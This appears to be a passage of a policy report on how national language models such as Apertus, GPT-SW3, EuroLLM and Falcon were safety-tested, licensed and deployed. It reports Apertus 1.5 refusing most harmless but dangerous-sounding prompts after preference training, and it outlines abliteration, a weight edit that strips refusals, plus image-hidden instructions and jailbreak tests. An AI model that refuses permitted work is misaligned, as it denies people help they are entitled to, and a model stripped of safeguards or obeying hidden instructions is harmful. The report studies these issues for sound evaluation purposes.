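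### Turning the charter into a test

The team also tried to derive a safety test from the Swiss AI Charter. It gave Alibaba's Qwen3-32B the Charter's article on preventing harm and prompted it to identify the kinds of behaviour the article forbids. Qwen listed nine, including enabling discrimination, responding badly to talk of self-harm, and undermining humanitarian efforts. It then generated three situations for each kind of behaviour and three prompts for each situation, for a total of 81 prompts. The model under test answers them in batches. A judge model then writes a one-sentence justification for each answer and labels whether the harm occurred.

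The idea is attractive because it connects published principles to measurable behaviour, and the team could repeat the test whenever the Charter changes, but the test is rough. One situation concerns gender stereotypes in career advice, with prompts such as a girl who likes art asking what job to pursue. Harm would appear only by comparing the answer she gets with the answer a boy gets, and the test includes no prompts from boys. The model also has to answer several questions at once, briefly, which is unlike a real conversation with someone in distress.

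Hernández-Cano and colleagues tell readers to treat the machine-written material as a debug log. They expect much of it to duplicate existing benchmarks and point out that it includes no legitimate requests that an overcautious model might refuse. The appendix gives no pass rate. The method is promising, but it hasn't yet produced evidence about how well Apertus follows the Charter.

### Apertus 1.5: better scores, more refusals

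EPFL and its partners published the safety scores for Apertus 1.5 in October 2026, more than two months after they released the model for anyone to download.

The new test suite is much broader, adding toxicity prompts in seven languages, hostile prompts in eight, and tests for invented facts and for attempts to override a deployer's instructions. The report also gives several scores at different stages of post-training. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The 8B model then went through a further stage of alignment with the charter.

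| Model and stage | BBQ | ToxiGen | WMDP | Charter alignment | Over-refusal, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B after example answers | 62.9 | 53.8 | 51.7 | 33.4 | 3.6 |
| 8B after reinforcement learning | 67.4 | 73.3 | 50.7 | 34.3 | 7.6 |
| 8B after DPO | 67.8 | 81.9 | 53.4 | 56.8 | 79.0 |
| 8B as released | 67.6 | 81.7 | 53.4 | 66.7 | 81.5 |
| 70B after example answers | 65.7 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 41.7 | 2.9 |
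| 70B after reinforcement learning | 68.1 | 83.8 | 56.1 | 50.9 | 24.7 |
| 70B after DPO, as released | 80.5 | 86.8 | 56.9 | 72.2 | 67.6 |

The larger model scored much higher than the first version, rising from 67.4 to 80.5 on BBQ and from 70.3 to 86.8 on ToxiGen. Its BBQ score would be higher than that of every model in the 2025 comparison if the tests used the same settings. The smaller model gained less than four points on each test.

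Preference training evidently taught Apertus 1.5 to refuse most requests that merely sound dangerous. The developers measured over-refusal on the hard part of OR-Bench, a set of prompts that sound harmful but mostly aren't, and that several leading models had refused. The 8B model refused 7.6% of them before preference training and 79.0% afterwards. The 70B model's refusal rate rose from 24.7% to 67.6%. The report cautions that refusing is right for some of these prompts, so only the trend is meaningful.

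The charter scores rose at the same stage. They measure how often a judge using the charter prefers the model's answer, with a correction for length. The judge may favour cautious answers, or the models that supplied the preferred answers may have been cautious themselves. Either way, the outcome fits badly with the charter's principles of respecting people's autonomy and avoiding paternalism. It also means that a better HarmBench score for this version can't be taken as a sign of better judgement without considering the over-refusal figure.

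Scores on WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge, hardly changed during post-training. The released models scored 53.4% and 56.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. The test software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four answers, so a refusal can't hide the model's knowledge. Refusal training therefore leaves that knowledge in place, unlike the pretraining data filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

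The report also gives each model an overall average over 37 tests, including WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge. The published averages come out right only if a higher WMDP score counts as better. The effect is tiny, about a third of a point for the larger model, but a safety team would want the WMDP score to fall, so the average could mislead anyone choosing between two versions.

### More thorough manual tests

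For version 1.5, the team tested every release candidate by hand before publication. Whoever decided on the release then received the full results and a recommendation from the head of safety and security. This process is a clear improvement on the first version's, although the report's account of the tests doesn't include who made the decision.

The testers used English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. The German, French and Italian tests cover three Swiss national languages that LinguaSafe leaves out. The testers included Serbian because many people in Switzerland speak it and because the model was trained on relatively little Serbian text, especially in Cyrillic script.

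Where they assumed a malicious user, the testers also examined "abliterated" copies of the models. Abliteration removes refusals without retraining. Someone records the model's internal activity on requests it refuses and on requests it answers, and takes the average difference as the direction of refusal. With $\hat r$ as that direction, scaled to length 1, each relevant weight matrix $W$ becomes

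$$W' = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} W,$$

so the model can no longer produce activity in the direction $\hat r$. It mostly keeps its other abilities.

The abliterated models wrote realistic-looking recipes for indiscriminate weapons, but none was sufficient to build one at home or went beyond what is available online. The team attributes this to "concept collapse", which presumably means that the model conflates related substances or steps. The team found no useful dual-use information.

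The weapons test was narrow. The team assumed a moderately skilled attacker working at home, and excluded nuclear weapons and the production of biological weapons, which needs specialised equipment. The team argues that weapons tests matter for the most advanced models but are not a primary concern for a medium-sized one. That is probably right for now, but a score of 57 on WMDP is a reason to recheck the assumption with each version. The team did give early access to the models to a cybersecurity company, a defence research centre and Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's centre for protection against such weapons.

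For sexual abuse, the testers used cases from published Swiss Supreme Court decisions. The acts in these cases are unambiguously illegal, which avoids arguments about what a model should refuse. Apertus 1.5 refused significantly more often than the first version and performed about as well as other open-weight models of its size. Its abliterated copy was no more helpful to an abuser than the abliterated models already in circulation.

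The team also ran new tests. They hid instructions in images, including white text on a white background, a trick that had worked on commercial models. Apertus 1.5 didn't follow the hidden instructions. It also seldom repeated known false stories from propaganda campaigns or took sides when asked who owns a disputed territory.

Most of the remaining failures were in Serbian. The models refused fewer weapons requests in that language, did not consistently warn users about harmful health advice, and sometimes went along with a false suggestion that a real person was being sued. Serbian had been one of the larger Apertus model's better languages in LinguaSafe. LinguaSafe tested the previous version on a different task, but the contrast suggests that a multiple-choice test of recognising unsafe prompts is a poor substitute for testing the model's replies in conversation.

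The team again judged its model partly against competitors, and decided not to block the release over the health and defamation problems because Apertus did better than other commonly used open-weight models. Serbian speakers in Zurich therefore got a model that its developers knew had weaker safeguards. The report discloses this in a table that compares its tests with two standard lists of AI risks and marks the gaps. For example, the team did not specifically test financial, legal or electoral advice. Legal advice would be a good gap to fill first, because public offices may use the model.

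### EuroLLM, GPT-SW3 and Falcon

The EuroLLM team reports its models' results on reasoning, instruction following and translation, none of which is a safety test. The most informative safety scores for EuroLLM are therefore from the Swiss comparison, which covered the older 9B model and the 22B preview. The final EuroLLM-22B came out three months after that comparison. Its refusals may be better or worse than the preview's, since they depend on post-training examples that the team could change right up to the release. The EuroLLM developers could check this with little effort by running the Swiss team's published test software, preferably with an over-refusal test and in more than one language.

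Ekgren and colleagues had fewer options when they evaluated GPT-SW3. They explain that no suitable benchmarks existed for models that write in the North Germanic languages, and HarmBench appeared only in 2024. They measured how well the models predicted text that they had kept out of training, using a perplexity per character:

$$\text{PPL}_c = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

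where $t$ is the number of tokens in the text and $c$ the number of characters. Dividing by characters is fairer to models that cut text into longer tokens. The 40B model scored 1.92 on Swedish and 1.97 on English, so it was roughly as uncertain about each character as someone choosing between two equally likely ones. This is a good test of fluency, but it can even reward bad behaviour. If the held-out text includes posts from an abusive forum, the model that predicts the insults best gets the best score.

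The Swedish team also ran 11 standard English tasks on common sense, logic and school science. None of them measures bias, toxicity or refusals, but HeadQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from Spanish healthcare exams, is indirectly relevant to safety. The 20B model got 31% right without examples and 23% with five examples, close to the 20% to 25% expected from guessing. Ekgren and colleagues later trained this model to answer users, and some of their training examples came from the Swedish pharmaceutical formulary. That may have taught GPT-SW3 to discuss medicines in the confident tone of a reference work without giving it much medical knowledge. A clinic would want to test for this before letting patients use the model.

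The Swiss comparison didn't include a Falcon model, so Falcon can't be compared with the other national models on these tests. TII found that RefinedWeb is about as toxic as an older dataset, but the toxicity of training text is weak evidence of what a chat model will write or refuse. Scores from TII's own tests would help only if TII named the exact model version, the jailbreaks and the judge. Falcon-Emirati should also be tested this way in Arabic, because English benchmarks don't predict how a model will behave in Arabic. The natural comparison would be with Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, which was also built for Arabic speakers.

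## How openly were the models released, and on what conditions?

Anyone can now download GPT-SW3, EuroLLM, Apertus and most Falcon models. AI Sweden shared GPT-SW3 only with approved Nordic users for most of 2023, while the EuroLLM and Apertus teams released their weights to everyone from the start. TII changed Falcon's licence repeatedly. The licence conditions mainly affect companies and public bodies, because a developer is unlikely to identify a private person who misuses a model.

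### GPT-SW3: approved users first

AI Sweden invited applications for access to GPT-SW3 on 23 January 2023. Gillblad (2023), in *GPT-SW3 Pre-release*, explained this caution by warning that people could use the models to write hateful or misleading text, and that the models might contain biases or sensitive information from their training data. But he argued that developers could only learn to reduce these problems by letting people try the models on real tasks.

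AI Sweden's *GPT-SW3 license* required applicants to belong to a Nordic company, university or public body, give an email address there, and describe what they wanted to use the model for. Individual applicants also had to point to a recent piece of work, such as an article or a product. AI Sweden checked every application by hand and gave successful applicants access to a private page on Hugging Face.

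AI Sweden's terms were a modified version of the Responsible AI License (RAIL) for BLOOM, an earlier multilingual model from the BigScience research project. A RAIL lets people use and change a model but forbids certain uses. AI Sweden's version had 13 bans, including ones on medical advice, fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights, and text for use in policing, immigration or asylum cases. Users also had to label the model's text as machine-generated and send AI Sweden feedback. If they gave others access, they had to impose the same bans and report who those people were.

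AI Sweden therefore had a list of the people who held the weights, which few developers of downloadable models have. The list was reliable only if users were honest. Meta used a similar approval system for its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and someone posted the weights publicly within about a week. The Swedish licence also reserved a right to restrict misuse remotely, but this had little practical value because users can run the weights on a computer with no connection to AI Sweden.

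On 16 November 2023 AI Sweden opened the models to everyone. Sahlgren (2023), in *Open release of GPT-SW3*, called this the natural next step given users' feedback. Ekgren and colleagues report that the restricted phase revealed no significant flaws or adversarial effects. They say this phase lasted about six months, although almost ten months passed between the two announcements.

This is weak evidence that an open release was safe. The users had promised not to misuse the model, and AI Sweden knew their names and employers. Such users may well notice that a model invents facts or repeats someone's phone number, but they have little reason to test how well it writes threats or scam emails. Because the conditions kept abusers out, AI Sweden couldn't learn what they would do. It would have learned more from a few paid testers instructed to attack the model.

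The restricted phase is also weaker evidence about the instruct models than about the base models. AI Sweden trained the instruct models partly on Dolly, a dataset that the American company Databricks published in April 2023, so they can't have existed when the restricted phase began. AI Sweden had banned medical advice in January, but in November it used a licence without that ban to release models trained partly on the Swedish pharmaceutical formulary.

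AI Sweden nevertheless had good reasons to release GPT-SW3 openly. Sahlgren wanted businesses and public bodies to be able to build products on it, and AI Sweden was already exploring a digital assistant for the public sector. Ekgren and colleagues also cite transparency and reproducibility. They were running a project in which organisations tried the models on real work, and they found a clear need for models that organisations could modify and host themselves, even if these were slightly less capable than the leading commercial ones.

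The text of the new licence (AI Sweden, 2023) has little in common with Apache 2.0, although Ekgren and colleagues describe it as a slightly modified version. Commercial users must credit the developers, and anyone who redistributes the model must maintain "a standard of safety" that the licence doesn't define. Users are instructed to follow separate guidelines and use policies, but the licence itself lists no forbidden uses. It also caps the liability of AI Sweden's parent organisation to a user at €500 or the amount the user paid in the past year, whichever is less. Since the model is free, the cap is normally zero.

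AI Sweden's staged release was still better than releasing the model openly at once. It delayed the open release by less than a year, and if a user had found a serious flaw, AI Sweden could have fixed it while only a known group held copies. The Apertus team later did something similar on a small scale when it showed version 1.5 to a few expert organisations before release.

### Falcon: from royalties to a four-point policy

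TII first released Falcon 7B and 40B under a May 2023 licence that let researchers use the models for free but required anyone who expected revenue from them to apply for permission (TII, 2023). The usual royalty was 10% of yearly revenue above $1 million, and the royalty terms also covered other models trained on Falcon's output. The licence had no acceptable use policy and placed no limits on harmful use.

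TII dropped the royalties on 31 May and put Falcon 40B under Apache 2.0. Its announcement, *Technology Innovation Institute’s Falcon 40B Spearheads Open-Source AI Movement, Removes Royalty Barriers* (2023), cited global demand for inclusive access and the UAE's position as a leader in AI. It also claimed that Apache 2.0 ensures the availability of safe software, but a licence can't make software safe, and Apache 2.0 permits any use.

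With Falcon 180B in September 2023, TII returned to a licence of its own. The table shows how the conditions changed.

| Date | Models | Commercial use | Acceptable use policy | Selling shared access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Falcon 7B and 40B | With permission, usually for a royalty | No | With permission, usually for a royalty |
| 31 May 2023 | Falcon 40B | Free | No | Free |
| September 2023 | Falcon 180B | Free | Yes | Only with a separate licence |
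| May and August 2024 | Falcon 2 11B, Falcon Mamba 7B | Free | Yes | Free |
| December 2024 | Falcon 3 | Free | Yes | Free |

TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) for Falcon 180B prohibits users from breaking the law, exploiting or harming minors or other living beings, spreading verifiably false information to harm others, and defaming or harassing people. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) for Falcon 3 repeats these rules almost word for word. Much of what they prohibit is already illegal in many countries, so these rules add little to the law. They also leave out most of what AI Sweden banned in its restricted phase, including automated legal decisions and medical advice.

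TII explained that a company could run Falcon 180B for its own tools, on its own or rented computers, but needed a separate licence to sell direct access to a shared copy. For example, a cloud company would need one to charge outside developers for each request. Under the licence texts, finished products that use Falcon in the background, such as a translation app, were exempt (TII, 2024).

This rule was probably meant to protect TII's business, but it could also have helped with safety. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Falcon 180B take up 360 gigabytes, which is more than the combined memory of four of the largest AI processors common in 2023. Most people would therefore have used the model through a hosting company. TII would have known which companies those were, and could have made watching for misuse a condition of the licence. The rule would achieve much less for a 7B model,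 which takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming computer. TII had dropped the rule by Falcon 2.

TII has continued the policy approach with newer models. The Decoder reports that TII put Falcon H1R 7B, a small reasoning model, on Hugging Face under the Falcon LLM licence, which allows free use. Gulf News' *New Abu Dhabi AI models speak Emirati, transcribe six languages* mentions access to Falcon-Emirati, launched in October 2026, through a platform called Falcon Chat. If TII offers the model only there, it will be able to monitor use and correct or withdraw the model, which it can't do with its downloadable models. But outside testing would be harder, because TII could change the model between tests without telling the testers.

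TII has some sensitive uses in mind for the new models. Hakim Hacid, chief researcher at its AI centre, suggests in WAM's *UAE research innovations strengthen national AI capabilities* (2026) that they could support clinical documentation, communication with patients and government services. TII launched Falcon-Emirati together with Falcon-ASR, which turns spoken Emirati Arabic into text and could be used to transcribe tapped phone calls as well as to produce subtitles. Even if TII applies its four-point policy to Falcon-ASR, the policy would do little to restrain the authorities in Abu Dhabi, because their own laws largely determine which surveillance is legal there.

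Another Abu Dhabi research institute, IFM, has been much more open. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* describes K2 Horizon, a family of six models that IFM released in September 2026. IFM published the weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints of models with up to 375 billion parameters, about twice as many as Falcon 180B. Falcon's more limited openness is therefore TII's choice, not something the UAE requires of every developer.

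### EuroLLM, Apertus and TildeOpen

EuroLLM, released under Apache 2.0, has the simplest conditions. Anyone who passes on the model must include the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. The licence forbids no uses, so the consortium has no contractual say over what anyone does with the model. The lack of a use policy probably makes little difference to criminals, but a public body cannot learn from the licence which uses the developers considered unsuitable.

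The Apertus team published more of the training process than the other main developers. On the model card for the first 70B version, EPFL and its partners link to scripts for rebuilding the training data and offer intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Researchers can use these checkpoints to run experiments that would otherwise be too expensive. For example, a researcher could test whether filtering the last tenth of the text would have made Apertus less toxic by starting from a checkpoint near 13.5 trillion tokens and repeating only about 10% of the original run of 15 trillion tokens.

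The scripts are slightly less useful than a copy of the data because they depend on other organisations keeping the collections online. If one of them deletes pages after a complaint, a dataset rebuilt later will differ from the text Apertus was trained on. This drawback is acceptable because it lets those organisations honour such complaints.

The team released version 1.5 under the Apache 2.0 licence with an acceptable use policy. This is a little awkward, because the policy restricts some uses that Apache permits. A company accused of breaking the policy would presumably argue that the licence overrides it.

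The Latvian company Tilde released TildeOpen, a 30B model, under CC BY 4.0, a licence that requires little more than credit to the author. Tilde trained the model on 2 trillion tokens with money from the European Commission, mainly for speakers of 19 Nordic and Eastern European languages. The company released only a base model, and the model card, *TildeOpen-30b*, warns that it isn't yet adapted to follow instructions or "aligned with safety features". Tilde planned to build a translation model on it next.

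Releasing a base model without refusals adds little to the danger, because the Apertus and EuroLLM teams also publish their base models and an abuser can already use those. Turning a base model into a chatbot is also fairly easy. Ekgren and colleagues used 331,040 samples of at most 2,048 tokens each to train GPT-SW3 to answer users. That is under 0.7 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the text used in pretraining. A third party could do the same with TildeOpen and leave out the refusals.

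The main danger is that someone well-meaning deploys the model without realising what it lacks. An Estonian town that wants a chatbot, for example, might pick TildeOpen because it writes good Estonian. Tilde's warning is useful here because it is clear and easy to find, and OpenEuroLLM gives a similar one for Prelude 9B. Both developers would do more good by also publishing a small set of refusal examples in their languages, which the town could use to train the model.

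### What open release makes possible

The Swiss team could produce the EuroLLM safety scores in the last section because the weights were open. It didn't need the consortium's permission to run HarmBench on the models or publish the results. The same researchers couldn't even have applied for access to GPT-SW3 during its restricted phase, because they worked outside the Nordic countries. Developers seldom publish unflattering comparisons with their rivals, so letting outsiders test models and publish the results freely is probably the best safety argument for releasing weights.

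Full openness also lets testers look for the causes of a model's behavior. If testers find that an open-weight model insults a minority, they can measure how often it does so but can only guess why. With Apertus, they can search the training text for the insult, find the checkpoint at which the model began to repeat it, and test whether post-training made it rarer. Only a state or a large company could repeat the entire training, however, because the main run of the 70B model took roughly 6 million processor-hours.

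Open weights also let organisations run a model locally, as Ticino does for its in-house translation service. An organisation can then keep its documents private and use a version it has tested for as long as it likes, whereas a commercial provider may change or retire a model at short notice. For a migration office or a hospital, this control can matter more than having a better model.

### What it costs, and how the developers reply

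When people run a model on their own computers, the developer can't see what they enter. This keeps a hospital's patient records private, but it also hides misuse. OpenAI can close the account of a fraudster who asks ChatGPT for hundreds of scam letters, and it can add a filter for all users overnight. EuroLLM's developers would never learn of the letters, and if they published a safer version, the fraudster could keep using the old one.

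The Apertus model card invites people to request deletion of their personal data, but the developers can't delete anything from copies that others hold. They planned an output filter that users should download again every six months, but it protects personal data only in copies where users install it. Users can also easily remove a model's refusals by retraining it or by abliteration, which suppresses the internal activity that produces them.

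Ekgren and colleagues reply that the debate about apocalyptic risks from language models is "greatly exaggerated". They think it is more realistic to worry that a few companies will control the technology, and that people will expect too much of models they can't examine. National open models are a remedy for both. This is a fair case for building GPT-SW3, and nobody has shown that a 40B model from 2023 could cause a catastrophe. But it leaves out the smaller harms that Gillblad had listed in January, such as hateful and misleading text, and people can use an open model to harass others even if it reduces the power of large companies.

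The Apertus team replies by comparing its model with other open-weight models, which criminals can already download. This argument is good for English but weaker for languages in which a national model is better than its rivals. In Ekgren and colleagues' perplexity test, where lower is better, the 40B GPT-SW3 scored 1.93 in Norwegian, compared with 2.27 for Falcon 40B and 2.42 for GPT-NeoX, both open models. The test text came from GPT-SW3's own data collection, which probably improved its score somewhat. Even so, people who wanted convincing Norwegian text in 2023 and couldn't use a commercial service had a reason to choose GPT-SW3, and that included scammers as well as textbook writers.

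A national model therefore adds most to the risk of misuse where it best fulfils its purpose. For today's models this risk is acceptable, because fraudsters can also use commercial chatbots, and better Norwegian helps far more honest people than dishonest ones. The balance could change with a much more capable model. If developers misjudge the risk from Norwegian scam letters, banks and the police can deal with the consequences afterwards, but that may not be possible if they misjudge the risk of a model helping with biological weapons. Since publication can't be undone, developers of larger models have good reason to copy AI Sweden's two-stage release, with testers who try harder to break the model.

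### Can anyone enforce the conditions?

To enforce a licence against someone who misuses a model, the developer has to learn of the misuse, work out that its model was involved, find the person responsible, persuade a court or arbitrator that the licence applies, and make sure that the person stops. With a private individual, the attempt usually fails at the start. A bank that receives a scam email in good Swedish can't tell whether GPT-SW3 or ChatGPT wrote it, and AI Sweden has no register of who got the open version from a friend or another website.

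It is also uncertain whether the licence is legally enforceable. Copyright protects human creations, and it isn't settled whether the numbers produced by a training program qualify. If they don't, a developer has to rely on contract law, which binds the people who accepted the terms. Someone who received a copy without seeing the licence could plausibly claim not to have agreed to its terms.

AI Sweden's open licence has the stronger written terms. If a user breaks them, AI Sweden can end the licence, and the user must then delete every copy. Swedish law applies, and disputes go to arbitration in Stockholm. But the licence itself names no forbidden uses, so AI Sweden would have to show which guideline the user broke and that the guideline was in force at the time.

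TII's licences have a clearer list but weaker remedies. They grant an "irrevocable" copyright licence, and the only clause that ends any rights applies to users who sue over patents. TII could argue that its permission depends on following the use policy, so anyone who breaks the policy loses permission. A court might accept this, but the licences don't specify which country's courts or law would apply. The Falcon 180B licence also contains a drafting mistake. It requires people who pass on the model to include the hosting restrictions "set out in Section 8", but Section 8 covers trademarks and the hosting restrictions are in Section 9.

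Outsiders cannot easily tell whether anyone has enforced these licences. Arbitration is normally private, and a developer can settle a complaint with an unpublished letter. There was probably little to enforce during GPT-SW3's restricted phase, since Ekgren and colleagues report no adversarial effects. AI Sweden's open licence allows the organisation to disclose violations publicly but does not require it to. A developer could write a short yearly count of complaints and the action taken in perhaps a day, and publishing it would let the public judge whether the conditions are enforced.

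Licence conditions can be easier to enforce against organisations that operate openly. TII could have found an unlicensed host of Falcon 180B with a web search, since a company that sells access has to advertise it. Public bodies, which are among the main intended users of national models, also operate openly. If a Swedish agency had used GPT-SW3 to assess asylum claims during the restricted phase, a journalist could have requested the documents under Sweden's freedom of information law, and AI Sweden would have had clear grounds to object under the licence. AI Sweden dropped its ban on such uses with the open release, although the ban was one of the few it could realistically have enforced.

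## Who looks after safety once a model is released?

The developers of national models leave most safety work after release to deployers, the organisations that build a model into a service and run it for users. The Apertus team didn't train its first model to resist jailbreaks. It left that to guardrails, the filters and checks that a deployer puts around a model, and advised deployers to do further alignment and testing. AI Sweden doesn't offer support for GPT-SW3 and refers people with questions to community forums on Discord and Hugging Face.

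The legal terms divide responsibility in the same way. Winkler noted in *Apertus tested*, a hands-on review of the first version, that anyone who downloads the model must first agree not to hold the Swiss institutions liable for damage. The use policy from EPFL and its partners also makes deployers independently responsible for the personal data they process with the model. If a resident sues a canton over defamatory output from its Apertus chatbot, the canton probably can't pass the claim on to ETH Zurich.

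### Is it right to leave jailbreaks to deployers?

Suppose a town runs a chatbot for its residents. A small classifier first checks each message and blocks harmful requests. The software then searches the town's documents and gives the model the relevant passages and its standing instructions. A second classifier checks the model's reply before the resident sees it. The town can also keep logs and cut off users who repeatedly attack the chatbot.

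The Apertus team argues for relying on guardrails because anyone with the weights can train the model's refusals away. That is true, but the same person can also leave out the guardrails, which takes no effort. Guardrails only work against people who use the model through someone else's service, and those people can't retrain it. Jailbreak resistance in the model itself would help against the same people, so the fact that refusals can be removed is a poor reason to prefer guardrails.

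A better reason to leave filtering to deployers is that they can change a filter in an afternoon, while a new version of the model takes months. Services also need different limits, since a tool for training police officers has to discuss crimes that a homework helper should avoid. And a deployer can loosen an overly strict filter much more easily than a model that refuses too much, as Apertus 1.5 seems to do.

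Guardrails can make a large difference. LatticeFlow AI's *Is Swiss LLM Ready for Enterprise Adoption* reports that Apertus rejected at most 21.2% of attacks without guardrails and 99% with them. LatticeFlow AI is an ETH Zurich spin-off that sells AI testing, so it has an interest in both the model and the result, but the gain is too large to dismiss. A filter that blocked every message would score 100%, so a deployer also needs to know how often it blocks legitimate messages. If a town's chatbot gets 10,000 messages a month, 10 of them malicious, a filter that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly blocks 2% of other messages will stop about 10 malicious messages and 200 legitimate ones.

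Guardrails also make a model more expensive to run. Meta's Llama Guard 3, a free safety classifier, has 8 billion parameters, so running it beside the smaller Apertus model roughly doubles the memory a deployer needs. Llama Guard 3 officially supports eight languages, including German, French and Italian but not Romansh, Swedish or Estonian. A Swedish town that followed the developers' advice might therefore find that the standard free tool wasn't built for Swedish.

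### Who uses Apertus, and can they do this work?

By September 2026 Apertus had more than four million downloads from Hugging Face, according to Swissinfo's *Das Schweizer KI-Modell Apertus nach einem Jahr*. This figure is a poor measure of use because one automated system can download the same file every day. Lavrovsky, the community lead, knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reports that more than ten providers, including Swisscom and Infomaniak, host the model for others.

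The canton of Ticino's translation service uses a further-trained version of the model, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*. Further training can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, even when the new examples are harmless, so the published safety scores may not hold for Ticino's version. Weaker refusals matter less in translation, where refusing or softening a text could do real harm. The migration office may need to translate an asylum seeker's account of torture, for example. Ticino should therefore test mainly for omissions and mistranslations, which HarmBench and the other standard safety benchmarks don't measure.

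The Basel news outlet Bajour runs Apertus on its own equipment to prepare local political news. EPFL reports that Bajour's journalists also use a tool built on Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians whose actions contradict their earlier statements. If the model attributes a real statement to the wrong politician, Bajour could publish a false accusation. Journalists' habit of checking sources is probably the best safeguard here, but Bajour is also making its tools available to other newsrooms, which may check less carefully.

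Liip, a Zurich digital agency, is an example of a deployer that could do the work. It ran Apertus in production on ZüriCityGPT, its search tool for questions about the city. Josef Kruckenberg, who leads its generative AI projects, told Swissinfo that Liip had not used Apertus for clients because it did not seem mature enough. The division of labour worked as intended here because a skilled deployer tested the model and decided against using it for clients, but a small town without such staff might have gone ahead.

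Current AI has more money. It is an international partnership that plans to mobilise $2.5 billion over five years for public AI, and it built Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot that runs on Apertus, in seven weeks. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* lists provenance, openness, governance and multilingual capability as Current AI's criteria for selecting the model, but not resistance to misuse. Current AI did add protections that only a deployer can provide. Alpha Chat doesn't present itself as a person or encourage people to stay online, and users can delete all their data with one click. EPFL stresses that it neither operates the chatbot nor manages its users' data.

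Leaving all safety work to deployers also duplicates effort. If each of the 70 known deployments spent three months of one person's time on safety tests, the total would exceed 17 years of work, much of it on the same attacks. The developers could do the shared work once and publish a recommended set of filters with test results in each main language. They could try this on the Apertus service that CSCS is launching for Swiss academics, which will make CSCS a deployer too.

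### The UN audit of a system built on Apertus

The most detailed outside evidence on a deployed national model comes from the United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC), which provides computing services to UN bodies. UNICC worked with EPFL to test a system that answers questions about World Bank documents before opening it to the public. The system searches a collection and gives the model the most relevant passages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. UNICC had already added classifiers to refuse unsuitable questions.

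In *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM RAG Deployment*, the auditors put the same questions to this system and to a copy that used OpenAI's GPT-5 instead of Apertus. The table gives the main results.

| Test | Questions | Apertus | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, harmful answers, official classifier (lower is better) | 320 | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| HarmBench, harmful answers, second judge (lower is better) | 320 | 12.8% | 0.3% |
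| JailbreakBench, harmful answers (lower is better) | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| StrongREJECT, answers other than refusals (lower is better) | 313 | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Declined unrelated trivia questions (higher is better) | 200 | 35.0% | 86.5% |
| Declined relevant questions the documents can't answer (higher is better) | 496 | 22.6% | 72.2% |
| Correct answers, one document needed (higher is better) | 189 | 69.0% | 84.7% |
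| Correct answers, often several documents needed (higher is better) | 136 | 58.5% | 85.7% |
| Went along with a false claim in the question (lower is better) | 110 | 92.7% | 81.8% |

The HarmBench result of 2.2% is too good to be true. The official classifier couldn't process 47.5% of the Apertus answers, or 152 of 320, because they were too long. It flagged seven of the rest. The auditors define the rate as harmful answers divided by scored answers, but the published figure comes from dividing by all 320:

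$$\frac{7}{320} = 2.2\%, \qquad \frac{7}{320-152} = 4.2\%.$$

A Llama model, used as a second judge, checked all the answers and flagged 41, including 31 on which the official classifier had failed. It may flag slightly too many, since a person who reviewed 46 of its verdicts disagreed with four, judging all four answers safe. The true rate is therefore probably between 4% and 13%.

The auditors also present the 2.2% as a steep drop from 31.9%, which they wrongly describe as Apertus's published rate on direct requests. That rate was 10.3%, and 31.9% is the overall score, which includes jailbreaks. The second judge's 12.8% is no better than 10.3%, though the judges differ. The audit is therefore weak evidence that UNICC's surrounding software made Apertus harder to misuse.

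Only two of the seven flagged answers were clear successes for the attacker, and in both Apertus began to write false political claims about real people. The auditors suggest a filter for such requests. GPT-5 had a different fault. It returned an empty answer to 28.8% of StrongREJECT prompts, which is safe but would confuse an honest user whose question resembled an attack.

Apertus rarely declined to answer when it should have, which is a larger problem for a public service. When asked to name a British sitcom character, Victor Meldrew, it correctly answered that the documents didn't mention him, but added that he was "definitely" called Martin Plimpington. When asked about a Nigerian farming project that was missing from the collection, it described a different Nigerian project and cited a real document. The second mistake is worse because the citation makes the answer look checked.

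Apertus also attached correct figures to the wrong subjects. In an answer about grants to three African countries, it listed Comoros's amount as Madagascar's and Mozambique's as Comoros's. The auditors scored each answer on how similar it was in wording and topic to the right one, and Apertus scored within two percentage points of GPT-5. An organisation that relied on such an automatic score would therefore miss most of these mistakes.

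Much of Apertus's 92.7% failure rate on false claims reflects a lack of knowledge rather than a tendency to agree with the user. When the auditors asked the same questions with a true claim, Apertus answered only 15 of the 110 correctly. It accepted the false version of eight of those 15, or 53%, about the same rate as GPT-5 on the questions GPT-5 could answer. Adding left-wing or right-wing language made no detectable difference to how often Apertus corrected the claim, though a test with 110 questions could miss a small bias.

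UNICC calls the audit independent, but three of its six authors are from EPFL, including Martin Jaggi, who co-leads Apertus. The authors deserve credit for publishing unflattering results and the code that outsiders need to check them. But their conclusion is more favorable to Apertus than the study design supports. They attribute the gaps to the alignment, moderation and search software around the model rather than to "the base model itself". Both systems used the same search software, so the differences must come mainly from the two models, including their post-training, and any filters OpenAI runs on its service.

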